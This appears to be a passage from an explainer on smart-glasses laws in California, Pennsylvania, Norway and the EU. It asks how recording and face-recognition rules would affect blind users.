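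Bills aimed at glasses have dealt with recording. California's SB 1130, which Senator Eloise Gómez Reyes introduced on February 17, would make it a crime to use a wearable device to record someone without their explicit consent at a place of business where they reasonably expect privacy, according to LexisNexis' *Privacy concerns about smart glasses catch legislators eyes*. The bill could affect a blind employee whose glasses record video, but it isn't clear that it would cover glasses that compute a face template and discard the picture.

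Pennsylvania's House Bill 2603 would require a visible signal whenever glasses record. It still needed the state Senate's approval in November, according to WPXI's *Thinking of buying smart glasses for the holidays?* A brief search found no US bill specifically about face recognition in glasses, so it also found no proposed exception for disabled users.

Norway has gone further and temporarily banned smart glasses in places such as schools, hospitals, parks and playgrounds, according to Cybernews' *EU privacy watchdog raises concerns over privacy risks of smart glasses*. Without an exception, such a ban would keep a blind father from using his glasses to find his daughter at a playground.

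On November 27, Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain asked for a common EU approach to smart glasses, including close attention to face recognition. Biometric Update reports that they recognized the value of the glasses to people with impaired sight and didn't propose an EU-wide ban. They want clearer guidance on how the GDPR and the AI Act apply. *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* (Soares, 2026) reports Virkkunen's reply that the benefits for disabled people don't exempt the devices from EU law. She also expressed confidence in the existing rules, but they don't make clear whether a blind employee in Berlin may enroll a colleague who has agreed to it.
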